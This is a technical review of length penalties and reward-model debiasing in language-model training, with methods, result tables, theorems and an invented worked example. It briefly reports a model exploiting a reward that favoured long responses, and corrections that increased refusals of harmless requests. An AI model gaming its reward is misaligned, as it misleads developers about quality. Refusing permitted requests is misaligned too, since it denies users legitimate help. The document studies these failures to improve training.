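One response to these failures is to apply the penalty only to correct answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a version from 2025 that gives wrong answers a reward of 0 and correct answers

1 − α · σ( (length − average length) / SD of length )

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, and the average and standard deviation come from correct answers to the same problem. With α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length earns 0.9. As long as α is at most 1, any correct answer earns more than a wrong one. This version also computes advantages by subtracting the average reward of the other answers, without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. The weight therefore doesn't cancel, and halving α halves the effect of length when all the answers are correct.

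A long correct answer can still have a negative advantage, because it earns less than the shorter correct answers in its group. *DRPO* (2025) worked through examples for several existing reward designs and found misleading signals in all of them. One design pushed training in the wrong direction in 6 of 10 cases. DRPO's method handles correct and wrong answers separately, so that a long correct answer doesn't count as a bad one.

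The second bonus-only run shows that leaving wrong answers alone may not prevent collapse. Lee and colleagues' method, ACOER, therefore adjusts the bonus during training. It measures length against a budget that follows the recent average length of correct answers. It raises the weight on brevity in steps of 2% while accuracy holds, and cuts it in steps of 5% when accuracy has dropped by more than two points.

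ACOER reached 88.4% on MATH-500 while cutting tokens per answer by 62%, to 2,134. On the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%, so ACOER may have removed some necessary reasoning, although the number of problems is small. The researchers report only one training run, which is weak evidence that the adjustments prevent collapse, because one of two runs with the simpler bonus was also stable.

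### Adapting the penalty to the problem

Wei and colleagues' method, LEAD, addresses the cancellation by calculating separate advantages for correctness and length before combining them with weights that change during training. The weight on length starts near 0.5 and falls to about 0.07. In the example with four correct answers, the shortest would then have an advantage of 0.07 × 1.34 = 0.09 instead of 1.34, before LEAD rescales the advantages across the whole batch.

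LEAD also sets a target length for each problem, equal to the average length of the model's current correct answers, and penalizes answers that are much shorter or much longer. If no answer is correct, it favors longer ones. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests for models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Training | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
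|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.9% | 9,213 | 68.2% | 6,631 |
| GRPO with fixed weights | 48.1% | 1,847 | 59.3% | 2,482 |
| DRPO | 50.7% | 2,647 | 64.0% | 3,466 |
| LEAD | 53.4% | 3,714 | 65.2% | 4,417 |

LEAD kept the most accuracy of the three but saved the fewest tokens. Its gain over the original small model is modest. Over three training runs it averaged 52.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The larger model lost three points, so even an adaptive penalty removed some useful reasoning there. All three methods trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens per answer, which probably accounts for part of the shortening.

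Other designs use the model's success rate to estimate how much reasoning a problem needs. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the length penalty on a correct answer by the share of attempts that solve the problem. If a quarter of the attempts succeed, a correct answer gets a quarter of the full penalty. Wrong answers get the full penalty. The penalty applies only to answers close to the length limit, so it should put little pressure on shorter ones.

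*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) goes further and rewards length on problems where longer reasoning is more accurate. The reward is

correctness + d · length / maximum length

where d is +1 if longer reasoning does better on that problem, −1 if shorter reasoning does better, and 0 if there is no difference. This avoids assuming that extra length is always waste. But the length term also applies to wrong answers, so in a group with no correct answers it alone determines which ones training reinforces.

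Even within one answer, some steps matter more than others. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that an equal penalty on every step severely reduced accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Its own step-level method cut average length from 4,676 to 3,486 tokens at the same accuracy.

### When nobody can check the answer exactly

Dropping the length penalty can also cause problems, especially outside mathematics. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), when a model was trained without the penalty, its final answers grew rapidly longer while its reasoning stayed about the same length. The paper interprets this as the model exploiting a reward that favored long responses. With the penalty, reasoning and answers grew together, and the answers stayed shorter than without it.

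*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) compares several penalties on the task of predicting a shopper's next search, which has many acceptable answers. The quality score combines agreement with the real search, support in the shopper's past behavior, and a language model's judgment.

| Reward | Quality | Outputs with visible reasoning | Median reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 73.2% | 97.0% | 62 tokens |
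| Fixed length penalty on all outputs | 64.8% | 0.2% | 0 tokens |
| Penalty only on good outputs, one budget for all | 74.0% | 97.4% | 42 tokens |
| Penalty only on good outputs, a budget for each input | 75.2% | 97.0% | 24 tokens |
| Full method | 78.6% | 98.5% | 14 tokens |

The fixed penalty on all outputs seemed to work at first, with quality at 72.8% and a median of six reasoning tokens, but the model later stopped producing any reasoning. The final model scored much lower than one trained on quality alone for basing its predictions on the shopper's behavior (0.39 against 0.76). Testing only fluency would have missed this damage, because the final model scored higher for fluent expression (0.81 against 0.76).

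The full method multiplies the quality score by a factor that shrinks as reasoning exceeds the budget for that input, and it limits this penalty when it would otherwise rank a clearly worse output above a better one. Outputs within the budget gain nothing from being shorter. The method protects useful reasoning only to the extent that the quality score reflects it. Because the same evaluator supplied the training reward and the final scores, some of the improvement may come from learning what that evaluator scores highly.

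## Tests for whether real signal was removed

Reports on correction methods usually cite the change in accuracy and how strongly the corrected model's output still correlates with the targeted feature. Neither measurement shows whether the method removed real signal.

Accuracy can drop because the method deleted information the model needs, or because the model gave up a shortcut that still worked on the test data. A drop after deleting a feature from a representation is also weak evidence that the model relied on that feature, though some researchers treat it as proof. Kumar and colleagues object that if the deletion also damages task features, accuracy drops even for a model that never used the deleted feature.

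A near-zero correlation between reward and a feature shows that the method removed the correlation, but not that the correlation was spurious. For example, subtracting the slope of reward against length leaves no slope on the same examples, whether the original slope came from bias, better content or both.

### Why biased labels cannot settle the question

Suppose raters judge 100 job applicants and wrongly reject ten qualified people from one group. A model that copies the raters has 100% accuracy against their labels, while a model that judges every applicant correctly has 90%. A correction that turned the first model into the second would appear to lower accuracy by ten points.

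Real labels can have this problem. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes an algorithm for finding patients with high health needs. Its designers used healthcare costs as a stand-in for need, and the algorithm favored white patients over Black patients.

*ABCFair* (2024) compares fairness methods on a school performance dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels, training every model on the biased ones. Accuracy fell as fairness rose when measured against biased test labels, but rose with fairness when measured against unbiased ones, and the methods that had looked better on the usual trade-off did worse. *How to be fair?* (2024) calls the trade-off false for this reason, and *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues that it sets fairness against past unfairness. The dataset shows that biased labels can reverse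 the ranking of methods, but one dataset can't show that fairness methods never remove real signal.

Biased labels also distort the measured gaps between groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests how well models outline regions of images, comparing their results against both clean and deliberately corrupted labels. On celebrity faces, when corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the gap measured with corrupted labels shrank from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap, measured with clean labels, grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. A correction that closed the measured gap could therefore widen the true gap.

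### Apply the method to a clean model

One test is to apply the correction to a model that doesn't use the spurious feature, which should leave the model unchanged. Kumar and colleagues ran this test on projection and adversarial training, and both failed. The test requires labels for the feature, enough training examples that share one value of it, and a way to measure how much predictions change when only the feature changes.

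If the model didn't rely on a shortcut before the correction, a fall in accuracy afterward means that the correction damaged task features. Greater dependence on the unwanted feature is also a bad result. Kumar and colleagues allow some of that feature to remain, as long as the correlated task features survive.

A model with a frozen last layer can fail the test even when the information survives, so researchers should repeat the test with a retrained last layer. The test can also miss damage to necessary features. For example, a model trained only on sentence pairs without "not" has never learned what negation does, so it has no knowledge of it to lose.

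### Swap the core and spurious features

Methods that infer which feature is spurious need a test of that inference. An experimenter can build two versions of a dataset, each with a different core feature, and run the method unchanged on both. This requires control over how the labels are generated, which usually means using artificial data.

A method fails this test if it removes the same feature both times, as EIIL did with color. Its success on a benchmark then depends on whether its built-in assumption happens to fit that benchmark.

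The experimenter should fix the method's settings in advance, because group labels in the validation data could otherwise reveal which feature is core and let the method pass without inferring anything. If a method must be told which feature is spurious, the experimenter has to swap the name too, and the test then shows only whether removing one feature damages the other. A pass on artificial data is also limited evidence about real data, where core features are usually more complex.

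### Compare examples where the feature is informative with examples where it is not

Average accuracy can hide a large loss on a minority of examples. To find it, researchers can group the test examples by whether the targeted feature is informative and compare the change in accuracy in each group. If the feature is response length, people could read the prompts without the responses and mark those that call for a detailed answer. Grouping by which answer won, as in the "length-sensitive" pairs of Bu and colleagues, can't separate useful length from bias.

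If a correction lowers accuracy mainly on examples where the feature is informative, that suggests it removed real signal. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2026 correction that tried to reduce a reward model's reliance on style by giving some preference pairs less weight. Accuracy fell by 44 points on safety prompts where the better response also had the more elaborate style. The developers traced this to pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. The correction gave those pairs less weight, so the reward model moved toward favoring short refusals of harmless requests.

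The comparison would also be useful for document embeddings. Fan and colleagues found no average loss on unrelated benchmarks after erasing source information from text embeddings, but they acknowledge that the projection also changes how the embeddings represent content. The change is larger when content and source are more closely related, so topics that appear mainly in one source are most at risk. An average over all topics could miss this damage.

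The test depends on people recognizing where a feature is informative. It misses signal in examples that they put in the wrong group.

### Edit the feature and the content separately

Edits can separate a feature from the content that usually accompanies it. Some are meant to change only the feature, such as saying the same thing in more words, and others only the content, such as replacing a useful paragraph with repetition of the same length. Someone has to check that each edit changed nothing else.

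If a score changes when only the feature changes, it is still biased, possibly in the opposite direction from before. The score has lost signal if it no longer responds to changes in content. Fein and colleagues' GSM8K answers, which are matched for correctness but not for length, are an example of changing only the feature.

A test can also miss overcorrection if the biasing feature appears only in wrong answers. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests language models that judge answers, using 500 examples for each type of bias. For formatting bias, wrong answers to mathematics questions have equations and step headers, while correct ones are plain text. For authority bias, wrong answers cite an expert. These pairs can show that a judge favors formatting or citations, but they can't show that it has overcorrected, because a judge that always chose the plainer answer would be right every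 time. Detecting overcorrection would require pairs in which the correct answer has the formatting or the citation.

Edits work poorly for necessary features. Deleting "not", for example, changes the meaning of a sentence, so an edit can't remove the word and keep the content fixed. Edited texts may also be unlike anything users or models would write.

### Vary the strength of the correction

A correction can fail because it is too strong or because it targets something useful. Lamparth and colleagues suggest separating the two by applying only part of it:

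corrected reward = r − c · g · feature

The slope of reward against the feature on the audit set is g, and c runs from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction). For several values of c, the developers train a policy, or select among sampled responses, and measure true quality. If some partial correction beats no correction, the full correction was too strong, and lowering c can fix it. If no partial correction does, Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the correction removed an informative part of the feature.

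In one published study, balancing preference data by length lowered the correlation between reward and length only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62. Yet the resulting policy won only 44% of comparisons with one trained on the uncorrected reward. Overshoot is an unlikely explanation for this failure because the correlation fell so little, though this is an inference made without running the full test.

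The test takes a lot of work because each correction strength needs its own policy or selection run and a trusted measure of quality. A negative result can also occur because the bias happened to push the policy toward better responses. This happens in Lamparth and colleagues' mathematical example of overcorrection. Length is spurious there by definition, but it accompanies quality in the model's responses, so quality falls steadily as the correction gets stronger.

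### Restore what the method removed

The most direct test follows the definition of lost signal. Researchers fit one predictor to the corrected representation Z and another to Z plus the removed information, using trusted labels from the setting where the model will be used. On new examples, they calculate

gain = loss with Z − loss with Z and the removed information

Suppose the loss is 0.60 bits with Z alone and 0.45 bits when the original input is added, so adding the input recovers 0.15 bits. If the same procedure recovers 0.05 bits for an ordinarily trained model, the correction accounts for the other 0.10 bits.

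A gain near zero is reassuring only if the predictors were able to use the information. Restoring features one at a time can miss signal that exists only in their combination. A positive gain doesn't settle whether a model should use the information, as the dispute over race in medicine shows.

The main obstacle is getting trusted labels. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, point out that these are hard to obtain in hiring, university admissions and content moderation, where models usually learn from past human evaluations. If those evaluations are unfair, restoring a removed feature can improve the model's fit to them just by restoring the unfairness. Their method bases predictions on expert-defined criteria, which changes what the model can use but doesn't supply the labels that the test needs.

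### Why reward corrections need tests on the policy's outputs

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They measure the change in true reward, which is the average true quality of the responses. They also measure drift, which is a change in the average level of any spurious feature that the correction did not target, such as a confident tone.

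| True reward | No drift in other spurious features | Drift in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

They place their own training experiment, in which a length penalty made a model overconfident, in the bottom right cell.

Developers usually test a correction on a fixed audit set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can reliably distinguish between successful correction, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection. The theorem covers ranking accuracy, win rates, correlation with length and any combination of these. It holds even if developers know the true reward of every audit response.

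The proof uses three features: length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds up all three, but the true reward is quality alone. The features are uncorrelated in the audit set, so the correction removes length and leaves confidence plus quality. Developers then use this same corrected reward to train four different starting models. If the features in each model's responses follow a normal distribution with variance 1, removing length from the reward has these effects on the trained policy:

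change in confidence = −corr(length, confidence) / β

change in true reward = −corr(length, quality) / β

where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rewarding length also increases whatever accompanies length in that model's responses, and the correction removes this side effect. The table uses β = 1. The proof allows any correlation between 0 and 0.5 where the table has 0.25.

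| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit set, the reward model and the correction are the same in all four cases, so every audit score is the same too.

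The theorem proves that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. It also requires the audit responses to come from a different distribution than the starting model's. If they do come from the starting model, developers can weight each one by exp(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy will do. That estimate is unreliable when the trained policy favors responses that the starting model rarely gives.

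Audit scores have some predictive value. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N selection and 0.61 with results under reinforcement learning. But reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

A second theorem gives sufficient evidence for telling the outcomes apart. Developers need the change in true reward and the drift in every other spurious feature, both measured on the outputs of the two trained policies. The theorem makes three technical assumptions:

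- Rewards and features stay within fixed limits on the starting model's responses, and have finite variance on the audit set.
- No tracked feature is redundant given the others.
- Each feature can vary while the others stay fixed.

The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by these same measurements. Developers therefore know from the theorem what to measure, but measuring it can be hard because they must know the true reward, or have a good substitute for it, and must list the spurious features in advance. The third assumption often holds only roughly. For example, a very short response has no room for many exclamation marks, so their number can't vary freely at a fixed length.

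The classification can also miss some substitution. It uses averages, so a policy that became overconfident on half its prompts and underconfident on the rest could show no drift. It also excludes drift toward partly informative features, since these don't count as spurious.

The choice of audit set can also change the outcome. In a simulation where reward depended nonlinearly on length, Lamparth and colleagues fitted the same kind of correction to two audit sets with different average lengths. The correction lowered true reward by 0.10 with one set. With the other, the estimated slope had the opposite sign, and the correction raised true reward by 0.14.

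### What published corrections report

Lamparth and colleagues looked for this evidence in 30 published works on correcting preference learning. None reported enough to establish a successful correction.

| Evidence about true reward | Works |
|---|---|
| It fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| It rose, but with too little tracking of other features | 12 |
| The effect of the correction was not measured or not isolated | 13 |

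Lamparth and colleagues' own tests provide the evidence of a fall for two of the five works in the first row. The twelve in the second row include ODIN, FiMi-RM and RRM. Their corrections may well have succeeded despite the missing evidence. A few works tracked something besides quality. One found that refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.1 to 0.7 points after its correction. None measured confidence in the policy's responses, although a length penalty is likely to affect it.

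Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward for best-of-N selection or a short training run, then reporting the true quality of the outputs along with their length, confidence and agreement with the user. The judge of quality should be independent of the reward, because a judge with the same criteria will tend to repeat the reward's errors. They also recommend using at least two starting models from different families, and audit sets labeled by different kinds of annotators, such as humans and language models.

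Developers should also report the spread of reward scores before and after the correction, because ranking accuracy doesn't reflect changes in the scores' scale. Even with all this evidence, developers can claim only that no substitution occurred among the features they measured.

### An invented example: one length penalty, two kinds of prompts

This example uses made-up numbers. A policy can give a short answer or one that is 200 words longer, and the starting model is equally likely to give either. Prompts ask either for an explanation, where the long answer is better by 2.0 points of true quality, or for a simple fact, where it is worse by 1.0 point.

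The reward model adds 1.5 points of length bias to every long answer. With this bias included, long answers lead by 3.5 points on explanation prompts and 0.5 on fact prompts. The developers fit a correction to an audit set in which 80% of prompts ask for explanations and 20% ask for facts. The average lead there is 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.9, so they subtract 2.9 points from every long answer. Long answers then lead by 0.6 points on explanation prompts and trail by 2.4 on fact prompts.

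The correction does well on the usual measures. Long answers no longer score higher on average in the audit set, and ranking accuracy there rises from 80% to 100%. But in actual use, half the prompts ask for explanations and half for facts. With β = 1, the policy gives the long answer with probability σ(lead). The table shows the results at different correction strengths. True quality is the average gain over always giving the short answer.

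| Strength c | Long answers to explanation prompts | Long answers to fact prompts | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 62% | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 94% | 44% | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 89% | 28% | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 79% | 16% | 0.71 |
| 1 | 65% | 8% | 0.60 |

The full correction lowers quality, but half of it raises quality, so the developers corrected too much. The loss comes from explanation prompts, where the fully corrected policy gives the better answer 65% of the time instead of 97%. On fact prompts, it does so 92% of the time instead of 38%. It gives the better answer more often overall (78% instead of 67%), but quality still falls because a wrong choice reduces it twice as much on an explanation prompt as on a fact prompt.

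Applying the method to a reward model with no length bias reveals the problem without testing a range of strengths. The leads would be 2.0 and −1.0, averaging 1.4 on the audit set. The method would subtract 1.4 even though there is no bias to correct, and true quality would fall from 0.75 to 0.60.

For the swap, suppose length is a core feature and the original leads of 3.5 and 0.5 entirely reflect real quality. The method receives the same scores and lengths, so it subtracts the same 2.9. True quality falls from 1.85 to 1.15.

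Editing answers shows what kind of damage the correction did. On an explanation prompt, adding 200 words that change neither content nor quality raises the original reward by 1.5 and lowers the fully corrected reward by 1.4. Replacing the useful detail in a long answer with repetition of the same length lowers both rewards by 2.0. The corrected reward therefore still responds to content but penalizes length too much.

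Now suppose that 60% of long answers and 10% of short ones admit uncertainty, and that the developers consider admitting uncertainty irrelevant to quality. The share of responses that admit it falls from 50% to 39% with the half-strength correction and to 28% with the full-strength one. In Lamparth and colleagues' table, the half-strength correction is a contaminated success and the full-strength one is harmful substitution. If the developers had not tracked how often responses admit uncertainty, they would have recorded the half-strength correction as a success and the full-strength one as an overcorrection.

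Finally, the developers restore length as a separate input and fit its weight to comparisons by trusted readers. The best fit gives 1.4 points back to each long answer, which produces the true leads of 2.0 and −1.0. If they used the original raters' comparisons instead, the best fit would give back all 2.9 points, including the 1.5 points of bias.
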